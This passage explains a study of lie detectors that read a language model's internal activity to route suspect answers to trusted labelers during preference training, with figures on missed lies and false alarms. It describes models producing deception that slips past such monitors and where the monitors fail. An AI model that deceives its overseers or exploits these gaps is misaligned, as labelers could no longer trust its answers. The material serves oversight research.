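Another way to save expert time is to send experts only the responses most likely to be false. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a lie detector for this purpose at the research organization FAR.AI. The detector is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity and is trained on examples labeled truthful or deceptive. It checks responses while a team is collecting preference labels. Suspicious responses go to a trusted, expensive labeler, and the rest go to a cheap one that plausible lies can fool.

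When the detector's training examples came from the same dataset as the responses it checked, the method worked better with larger models. With detectors set to catch 99% of the lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

The researchers then trained detectors on two other datasets and used them on the original task. All the detectors in the table caught 90% of the lies, but they differed greatly in how many honest responses they flagged.

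| Detector's training data | Honest responses flagged, Llama 70B | Honest responses flagged, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat (same dataset) | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 43% |

For 100,000 honest Qwen responses, the trusted labeler would have to review about 1,900 with the first detector. With the MASK detector, it would have to review about 67,000, which undoes most of the method's reduction in labeling work. Another version of the method rejects suspicious responses without review. It did almost as well when false alarms were rare, but with the MASK detector it would penalize the model for most of its honest answers.

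The source of the training examples also mattered. When a detector trained on text from other, more advanced models was set to catch a high share of an 8-billion-parameter model's dishonest responses, it also flagged more than half of the honest ones. Training the detector on that model's own writing reduced these false alarms, so in this case a grader less familiar with the material did worse.

These comparisons depended on knowing which responses were lies. DolusChat makes this easy because the conversation always contains enough information to identify the lie. A team working on a task it can't check would know how many responses its detector flagged, but not how many of those were honest or how many lies the detector missed.
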